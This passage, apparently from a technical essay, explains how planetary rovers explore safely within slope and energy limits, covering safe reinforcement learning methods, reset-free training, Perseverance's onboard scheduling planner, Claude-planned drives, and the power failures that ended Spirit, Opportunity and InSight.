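The rover with no requirement to be able to return learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, accepting more risk led to more exploration, but few mission teams would accept a 30% chance of being unable to return. When return had to be certain, the rover couldn't explore at all. The results appear to come from one run at each risk level, so the exact ratios may not be reliable.

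A simpler version of the constraint did as badly as having no constraint, even with the required chance of return set at 98%. It averages the rover's possible maps into one and calculates the chance of return from that. Suppose the rover assigns a 50% chance to a slope always being climbable and a 50% chance to it never being climbable. In the average map, each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the other nine will too, so the chance of climbing the slope is only 50%.

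Moldovan and Abbeel's method also plans with the average map, but it lowers the estimated chance of return when a move's outcome is uncertain. If the move's estimated probability of success is p, the deduction is 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a move that is certain to succeed and 0.5 for one with a 50% chance, so planning to try again no longer makes the slope look safe. The team found that the deduction was about twice as large as necessary, which makes the rover more cautious than the stated level requires.

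The result is a constrained Markov decision process that maximises exploration while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ. As with the example rover's average budget, the best policy is usually partly random. In the experiments, the randomness sometimes made the rover wander, so the team had it take the safest of the actions the policy proposed. Planning each step took about six seconds at the 98% level.

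Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation by checking the slope and the way back separately. Their rover enters a new square only if

- the slope on the way there is within the limit, even on a pessimistic estimate,
- the rover can reach the square from ground it already knows is safe, and
- it can get back to that ground without crossing unsafe slopes.

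The pessimistic estimate comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts heights near the places the rover has measured, with a margin of error for each prediction. The rover then chooses measurements that could enlarge the safe area.

The team tested this on a 120 by 70 metre area with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the check for a way back, it quickly ended up with no safe path to its next target. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

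These results depended on tuning the statistical model, which is harder to do for terrain that nobody has visited. The team also used smaller margins of error than its safety theorem requires. These margins are meant to make each round safe, but the risk can add up over 525 rounds.

Mapping all the safe ground also takes time that a rover could spend on science. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) have the rover expand the known safe area first and then collect rewards inside it. Their algorithm plans with the lowest plausible rewards inside that area and the highest plausible rewards in ground that might be safe. If the best plan still stays inside the known area, more exploration isn't worthwhile, and the rover stops expanding.

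On a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain with a slope limit of 25°, this rover collected 78% of the reward available to a rover that knew the terrain and rewards in advance. A variant that also considered how likely new ground was to be safe collected 81%, although its performance isn't guaranteed to be near the best possible. Without early stopping, the figure was 49%. Turchetta's method, which doesn't try to collect rewards, collected 34%. None of the rovers took an unsafe action.

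Doubling the number of measurements makes a Gaussian process take about eight times as long to compute. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however many measurements there are. On a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for Wachi and Sui's older method. The older method had one safety violation and the new one had none, though Murali's team ran the older method with different settings from the original.

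The team also reports certifying 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the older method. But the grid has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of different squares the rover found to be safe.

The faster method saves ten seconds of computing but needs more rounds of exploration, so it may not be worthwhile for a rover. A 20-watt computer uses less than 0.06 watt-hours in ten seconds, while the extra driving could use far more. The time saved would matter more on a rover whose processor is hundreds of times slower than the test computer.

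All four experiments limit slope but do not account for energy. In Moldovan and Abbeel's test, 15,000 moves of 20 metres would add up to 300 km, but the simulated rover had no battery.

### Returning with enough charge

For energy, returning means reaching a place to recharge. Before each move, the robot can apply the same test as a shield:

charge now − worst cost of the move ≥ worst cost from there to the next recharge

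"Worst" here means the highest energy use that the designer considers plausible. It should include delays, because the computer and heaters use energy while the robot waits.

Suppose the example rover wants to visit a dark crater and recharge in the sun afterwards.

| Part of the trip | Usual energy | Worst plausible energy |
|---|---|---|
| driving in | 100 Wh | 150 Wh |
| working and waiting | 50 Wh | 200 Wh |
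| driving out | 200 Wh | 350 Wh |
| total | 350 Wh | 700 Wh |

The rover should enter only if it has at least 700 watt-hours, even though the trip usually takes half that. It must start driving out by the time its charge falls to 350, so if the drive in goes well and it arrives with 600, it can use 250 for work.

In the slope experiments, a rover on safe ground could stop there indefinitely. But a rover in the dark loses charge even when it stands still, so waiting can leave it with too little charge to return. To judge whether it can return, the robot has to consider its charge as well as its position, and a solar-powered robot also has to consider the time.

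Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023), in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions*, study this problem for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where the low Sun casts long, moving shadows. If a fault delays the rover on its way out of a dark crater, its planned exit may be in shadow by the time it arrives. The rover therefore needs a policy that gives the best next move for every combination of position, time and charge, rather than a fixed route.

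The goal is for the rover to arrive with enough charge at a *safe haven*, a place with enough sunlight to power it for some time. In the team's model, faults occur at random at a known average rate per kilometre, and each one stops the rover for a fixed time. The program finds the policy with the highest chance of meeting this goal.

No fixed reserve can cover every possible run of faults. Suppose the rover has one fault every 2 km on average, each fault uses 100 watt-hours, and the drive out is 1 km. A reserve of 300 watt-hours covers three faults, but the rover will have four or more on about one drive in 570. The designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the rover could never enter the crater if its reserve had to cover the worst possible case rather than the worst plausible one.

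Rounding can also make a plan look safer than it is. The program divides time and charge into steps to keep the calculation manageable. If it rounds charge to the nearest 100 watt-hours, a rover with 660 appears to have the 700 it needs for the crater trip. Lamarre and colleagues show that common ways of rounding can underestimate the risk, and their own method is deliberately conservative.

### Practising without resets

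People can reach many robots to reset them, but doing so after every attempt takes too much time. *Reset-free learning* is meant to reduce that work. It is difficult even when the robot can't break anything. Sharma and colleagues increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to as many as 200,000. A simulated cheetah learned to run much less well until they changed how the algorithm estimated future reward. The same change didn't solve the problem for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target. The fish had to leave the target before it could practise reaching it again, while the cheetah could keep running.

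A common solution is to train a second policy that undoes the task. *Leave no Trace* also uses this reset policy as a safety check. Before each action, a critic predicts how well the reset policy could recover from it, and if the prediction is too low, the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world with traps, a stricter threshold reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. A simulated arm learned to push a puck as well as it did with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets.

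The critic has to learn which states are irreversible and can miss one early in training, so manual resets become rarer but are still sometimes needed. The robot might have to run its battery flat several times before the critic learned which charge levels are too low, so on Mars it would be better to calculate the minimum charge in advance.

Sharma's team compared three reset-free methods with ordinary training, which resets the robot frequently, on six simulated tasks. The reset-free robots got a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Ordinary training got a perfect score at inserting a peg into a hole, while the reset-free methods scored 2% or less. The reset-free methods did better at moving a mug around a table, scoring 94% to 98%, compared with 80% for ordinary training. When the robots started from unfamiliar positions, scores fell by 2% and 14% for two of the reset-free methods,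 compared with 37% for ordinary training. Practising from wherever the last attempt ended seems to have prepared those robots for more situations.

Another approach is to choose tasks that reset each other. Telrandhe and Sharma describe earlier work in which a robot hand practised this way for more than 60 hours without a person resetting it. Their own robot arm alternates between putting a cube in a tray and taking it out. In the first version, the policy for putting the cube in the tray failed all five attempts, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, but the training examples all began from a fixed pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts solved the problem, so this reset-free system still needed a small automatic reset.

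In later sessions totalling 51 minutes, the arm spent 27% of its working time on failed attempts when it kept trying, and 36% when it called for help after two failures in a row. The difference could be due to chance. A person still had to step in whenever the arm knocked the cube out of reach.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a newer system in which AI models that interpret images and text manage the practice. This can make practice more useful, but it can't free a robot from a state that no action leads out of. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that robots with few manual resets may still rely on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections, and recommends recording this help when evaluating them. A rover exploring new ground has no prepared workspace, and an expert on Earth may not be able to respond in time.

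### Training in simulation first

Rare risks are easy to measure in a simulator because a simulated rover can cross a slope 3,000 times and be reset effortlessly each time. Telrandhe and Sharma describe OmniReset, a system that uses simulator resets to start robots from as many different situations as possible. The resulting policies worked on physical robots without further training and could recover from failed attempts.

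However, the simulator measures only the risks it models. If it leaves out soft sand, no number of simulated drives will reveal the danger of sinking into it. Simulated drives will also miss any energy use that the simulator leaves out, just as DoubleBee's power model left out the energy used by stalled wheels.

Skalse and Abate suggest training the robot to avoid unsafe states and also risky states, from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. This leaves some room for error. If the simulated rover fails when its charge reaches zero, it may learn to get back to the sun with 5 watt-hours left, and a little extra wheel slip would then drain the battery before it got there. If training instead treats any charge below the most energy the return trip could plausibly need as a failure, the rover will learn to turn back earlier.

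After deployment, the designer also has to decide whether the robot should keep learning. Learning can help it adapt as the battery ages or the wheels wear, changes that may make a fixed policy unsuitable, but it may also lead the robot to try something irreversible. One compromise is to keep the policy fixed and update only the estimates of how much energy each move uses. A separate shield can then use these estimates to decide when the rover has to turn back. The estimates should rise quickly after a drive that uses more energy than predicted and fall slowly after drives that use less, because an estimate that is too low could strand the rover, while one that is too high only makes it turn back early.

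## How do Mars rovers stay within their energy limits?

People on Earth set limits on the battery charge of NASA's Perseverance rover, and a scheduling program on the rover, the Onboard Planner, fits the day's work within those limits. The rover doesn't learn from a reward how much energy to use. The rovers that learned to explore Martian craters without getting stuck existed only in simulation.

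Perseverance's main energy problem is how long to keep its main computer on. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that the rover uses more power than its generator supplies whenever that computer is on, even if the rover does nothing else. Most activities need the computer, so every schedule has to alternate work with naps to recharge.

### The cost of caution

Before the planner was in use, the team on Earth sent the rover a list of activities with fixed start times, covering one or more sols (Martian days). The team had to guess how long each activity would take and how cold the rover would be. An activity that overran could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, so the team allowed extra time.

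*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect of this caution on Curiosity, the older rover that NASA operated in the same way. Its operators chose durations long enough that an overrun cancelled an activity in fewer than one plan in 100. As a result, activities ended more than 20% early on average, and the rover stayed awake until the next start time. If a rover has five hours of scheduled work in a day and finishes each activity 20% early, it spends an hour awake without working.

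Cautious forecasts can also keep activities out of the plan. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, quotes a report from Curiosity's 1,170th sol, when the planned work would have taken the battery below its limits. The team cut back some weather measurements and dropped a step in which the rover empties a rock sample from its mineral analyser. Because operators usually overestimate energy use, a rover may have enough charge for some of the work they remove.

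### The limits that operators set

Perseverance's operators give the planner up to three limits on the battery's state of charge:

- The *minimum* is the lowest charge allowed at any time during the plan.
- The *maximum*, which is optional, is the highest charge allowed.
- The *handover* charge is what the battery must hold when the next plan takes over.

According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), the rover's battery charge must never fall below a set minimum, whereas most constrained reinforcement learning only limits an average. Planners for other missions have used the same kind of limit. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) describes a model of Beagle 2, a solar-powered lander lost on Mars in 2003, in which the charge had to stay between a safety minimum and the battery's capacity.

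Without a handover limit, a one-sol plan could use all the charge above the minimum, and the rover would have to begin the next plan with a long rest. With the limit, the charge can fall below the handover level during the day as long as the rover restores it by the end of the plan.

Total power at any one moment is also limited. The planner can't run two activities together if their combined power exceeds that limit, even if the battery holds enough energy for both.

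### How the planner builds a schedule

The planner starts from an estimate of the current charge and projects it forward through the day. It then goes through the activities in the order of priority that the operators chose. For each one, it

1. finds the times that satisfy the activity's own conditions, such as a time window or another activity that has to finish first,
2. adds any heating that the activity needs,
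3. works out when the rover would have to wake and sleep to keep its charge within the limits, and
4. places the activity if all of this fits, or leaves it out if it doesn't.

Then it moves on to the next activity. It never goes back to move or delete one that it has already placed.

Heating is the most complicated part. Motors and instruments must be warmed to a safe temperature before use, which takes longer in the cold morning than later in the day. Two activities that use the same part of the rover can share one warm-up. The same activity on Perseverance can therefore use different amounts of energy, whereas the consumption models used to calculate safe policies assign a fixed amount to each action in each state. To handle this variation, the planner divides the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each one.

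A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the limits work. A plan covers ten hours, and the battery starts at 60%. The minimum is 40% and the handover charge is 60%. Each hour of sleep adds 5 percentage points, and each hour awake uses 5, plus whatever the activity needs. The activities, in order of priority, are a two-hour drive that uses 10 points for the motors and 5 for heating them, an hour of photography that uses 5, and an optional one-hour rock scan that uses 5.

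The drive lowers the charge by 25 points in total, so the rover has to sleep for an hour first. If it started straight away, it would end at 35%. The photography lowers the charge by 10 points and has to wait until the battery is back at 50%. The rover can then sleep for four hours and reach exactly the handover charge. The planner rejects the rock scan because it would replace an hour of sleep with an hour of work and leave the battery at 45%.

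Suppose the drive then takes one hour instead of two. The planner makes a new schedule, and the scan fits:

| Hour | First schedule | Charge at end | Revised schedule | Charge at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sleep | 65% | sleep | 65% |
| 2 | drive | 50% | drive | 50% |
| 3 | drive | 40% | photography | 40% |
| 4–5 | sleep | 50% | sleep | 50% |
| 6 | photography | 40% | rock scan | 40% |
| 7–10 | sleep | 60% | sleep | 60% |

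With fixed start times, the rover would have spent the third hour awake and idle and ended the plan at 65% without doing the scan.

### What the planner gives up for speed

The planner never moves an activity after placing it, so it can miss schedules that would work. Suppose the rover can take photographs at any time of day but has to make a weather measurement at noon. If the planner has already scheduled the photographs for noon, it rejects the measurement, even though moving the photographs by an hour would make room for both.

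Gaines explains that the team accepted this to save computing time. The rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz, many times slower than a phone's, and about 90 other tasks share it. In the planner's first year, scheduling runs averaged 6 seconds.

The order of priority therefore matters a great deal. Because it is a ranking, not a score, a single high-priority activity can take the charge that three lower ones would have used, even if the three together would have produced more science. Choosing the order is hard because the rover may run the planner in many different situations during a day. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype tool that simulates many random outcomes to help operators choose, and another program that explains why an activity didn't fit in the plan.

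Perseverance's operators rank the activities and state the energy limits as percentages of battery charge, so they never have to decide how much science a unit of charge is worth.

### Revising the plan

A schedule goes out of date as soon as something takes longer than expected. The planner makes a new one when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than planned, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. In a later talk with the same title, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) gives an average of 16 revisions a day.

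Smaller deviations don't need a new schedule. A separate program checks the plan about once a second and can start the next activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if something isn't ready. If the delay gets too long, the program cancels the activity and the planner runs again. It also monitors actual temperatures, so on a warm day the rover starts heating later and uses less energy.

The limits apply to the predicted charge, which can be wrong. If a heater uses more energy than predicted, the real charge could fall below the minimum before the next revision. The team therefore built the planner on top of the protections it already used to catch mistakes in human commands. These include monitors for power draw, temperature and charge, and the team added more for the battery and for errors in the plan. All these protections serve the same purpose as a shield around a learned policy.

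The planner also has limited control over the rover. It starts the same command sequences that operators used before, instead of controlling motors or instruments directly. It can't change when the rover communicates with Earth, and its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as requests from the ground. A mistake in the planner could waste a day's work, but it would strand the rover only if several other programs also failed to catch it.

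The planner was difficult to test because each revision to the plan can change the rest of the rover's day. Chien reports that the team couldn't test every possible outcome, so it mostly tested the planner's abilities one at a time. The engineers also proved that the scheduling calculation always finishes. They ran rehearsals on a test vehicle on Earth and three short trials on Mars before the planner took over on 5 October 2023, about seven years after development began.

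### What the planner has achieved

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. In that time the rover completed 11,864 activities that people had requested, drove 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores, including one from Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. Problems with the planner never forced the team back to fixed start times.

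These totals show that the planner is reliable, but not how much it added, since the rover would have driven and drilled without it. Gaines gives more direct figures for the first year. The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, with up to 75 metres on a single drive, because operators could let a drive continue until it reached a limit on time or energy. In the same year, five incident reports involved flaws in the planner's software, and the rover lost an activity in two of those incidents.

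According to Gaines and colleagues, the planner's first version mostly let the rover finish early and sleep, which left more charge for later sols. Activities in this version could shrink or stretch but had to stay in order, according to JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. A second version lets the rover use the saved energy on the same sol, by extending a drive or doing an optional activity.

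Spending energy on the same sol also avoids the coin-tossing rover's problem of saving energy that a full battery can't store.

An informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the number of activities it did. The 7.7% is the better measure of what the rover gained, because the completion rate depends on which activities the operators propose. If they propose only optional activities that are almost sure to fit, the rover will complete nearly all of them. A rate of 96% might even mean that they could have proposed more.

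Chien sees more value in skipping sols that the rover would have spent only on recharging, which the team can do when the rover ends a plan with more charge than expected. An investigation that takes many sols then finishes sooner, although a count of optional activities wouldn't show this.

In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reported on a paper that puts the overall gain in science productivity at more than 10%. That seems plausible if most of the gain comes from the extra activities and the rest from skipping sols of recharging. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. All of these results compare the planner with an earlier period or an estimate, because nobody can send the same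 rover through the same terrain twice.

Flexible scheduling sometimes uses extra energy. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway in its start time, the planning software on the ground adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier. The rover then wakes sooner and has to keep the equipment warm for longer. Operators can avoid this by allowing more leeway, but they have to know that a narrow time window increases energy use.

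### The drives that an AI model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove a total of 456 metres along routes made by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Human operators normally study images of the ground and lay out a series of waypoints for the rover to follow, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* calls a "breadcrumb trail". JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the AI model created the routes for these two drives without human route planners.

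Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) overstates Claude's role when it describes the route as "planned and executed entirely" by the model. Claude chose the waypoints, which affect energy use because a longer or steeper route takes more energy. But choosing waypoints is a different job from setting the battery's limits or keeping the rover within them.

A rover's energy use also depends on how it drives between waypoints. From September 2024 to December 2025, Perseverance climbed the rim of Jezero Crater and began to explore beyond it. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe changes that let it drive on steep, broken slopes with more tilt and wheel slip than before, while limiting energy use and wear on the wheel motors.

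### Curiosity's shrinking supply

Curiosity landed in 2012 and runs on the same kind of nuclear generator as Perseverance. The generator turns heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. The plutonium loses half its heat in about 88 years, so after 13 years the heat has fallen by about 10%. The electrical output falls faster, because the parts that convert the heat also wear out. Curiosity therefore needs longer to recharge than it did when new, and the same day's work takes a larger share of its supply.

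In 2025 its team introduced two changes to save energy. The rover used to do most of its tasks one after another, and now it can combine some of them. For example, it can send data to a passing orbiter while it drives, moves its arm or takes pictures. If half an hour of radio contact overlaps with half an hour of driving, the rover is awake for half an hour less, which saves the energy that its computer and some of its heaters would have used in that time. Overlapping tasks raises the power the rover draws at that moment, so the team has to check peak power as well as total energy.

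Curiosity can also go to sleep early if it finishes its work ahead of schedule. This recovers some of the time lost to cautious estimates, much as the first version of Perseverance's planner did. It is far simpler than adding a planner that rearranges the whole day.

A fixed penalty weight would work badly with an ageing generator. If Curiosity had a policy that traded science against energy using a weight set in 2012, the policy would not use less energy as the supply fell, unless the designer had made the supply an input. Operators who work with charge limits can keep the same limits. As the generator weakens, less work fits between recharges, so they shorten the plan.

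### How three missions lost power

Perseverance and Curiosity have a power supply that changes slowly and predictably. Solar-powered missions don't, and three of them ended when they ran out of power.

The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and, as Anthropic recounts, never moved again. In earlier winters, Spirit's drivors had parked it on slopes that tilted its solar panels towards the low Sun. Once it was stuck, they could no longer do that, and it eventually lost power. NASA last heard from it in March 2010, as winter approached, and stopped trying to make contact in May 2011. A limit on battery charge alone wouldn't have saved Spirit, because it had lost the ability to move to a better energy supply months before its battery failed.

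Its twin, Opportunity, lasted until June 2018, when a dust storm spread around the planet and blocked out the Sun. On the last day that NASA heard from the rover, its panels produced about 22 watt-hours, roughly what a 20-watt computer uses in an hour. In January 2016, they had produced more than 460 watt-hours a day. NASA sent more than a thousand commands over the following months and declared the mission over in February 2019.

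No rule about energy use could have kept Opportunity running through a long enough dust storm. Even a rover that rests all day has to power its clock and keep its electronics from freezing. If the supply stays below what these tasks need, no policy can meet the energy budget, and the designer can only postpone the failure with a larger battery or better insulation.

The InSight lander detected marsquakes with a seismometer. Dust on its solar panels cut their output from about 5,000 watt-hours per sol after it landed in November 2018 to about 500 by May 2022. Its team at first planned to switch the seismometer off by the end of June. The lander would then have survived for some months longer but produced very little science.

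In June 2022 the team changed the plan and decided to keep the seismometer running for as long as it could. It turned off InSight's *fault protection*, the automatic system that shuts down equipment when something goes wrong, such as a drop in battery charge, because this system would have switched off the seismometer to save the lander. Without fault protection, a sudden problem could have ended the mission before anyone on Earth could respond. NASA last heard from InSight on 15 December 2022 and ended the mission six days later.

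The decision makes sense if a machine's survival matters only because of what it can still do. When InSight was new, a flat battery would have meant losing years of measurements, so a strict rule against low charge was worth the occasional lost day. By June 2022, following that rule would have preserved a lander that no longer had enough power to run its main instrument.

A learning robot with a low enough penalty for a flat battery might make the same trade, as the can-collecting robot did. InSight's team made the trade themselves by removing a particular protection on a known date, and NASA announced the change and the reason beforehand. A robot trained with a penalty weight would instead take the risk because of a number that someone chose during training, perhaps without realising that it had this effect.

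### A lander that can't recharge

All of Perseverance's battery limits are based on the assumption that the rover will recharge and work again the next day. The Europa Lander, which NASA has studied but not built, would operate on Jupiter's moon Europa for about 30 Earth days on a non-rechargeable battery. According to Gaines and colleagues, it would be out of contact with Earth for more than 42 of every 84 hours, and nobody could predict exactly how much energy its tasks would take or whether each attempt would succeed.

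A handover limit would make little sense for this lander, because any energy left at the end is wasted. The lander needs enough energy to stay warm and send its results to Earth, and should use the rest for science. A ranked list isn't a good way to choose which science to attempt.

Suppose the lander can try for a deep sample, worth 10 points, which uses 500 watt-hours and succeeds half the time. It can also take surface samples, worth 4 points each, which use 300 watt-hours and succeed nine times in ten. The deep sample is worth 5 points on average and a surface sample 3.6. The best plan depends on how much energy is left after the lander has set aside enough for heating and communication:

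| Energy left for science | Best plan | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 550 Wh | one deep sample | 5 |
| 600 Wh | two surface samples | 7.2 |
| 800 Wh | one deep and one surface sample | 8.6 |

No fixed order of priority gives the right answer in every row. A planner that always put the deep sample first would choose it at 600 watt-hours and have too little energy left for anything else. A planner that always put surface samples first would take only one of them at 550 watt-hours, for 3.6 points.

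The lander would therefore need a program that weighs each activity's value and chance of success against what else the same energy could achieve. This is close to a reinforcement learning problem in which the remaining charge is part of the state. The value of each watt-hour is then the science that the lander could otherwise have done with it, and this value changes as the battery runs down.

A program can calculate such a plan without learning if it has a good enough model of the lander. In 2022, JPL tested this approach, called *decision-theoretic planning*, in field trials for the Europa Lander on Alaska's Matanuska Glacier.
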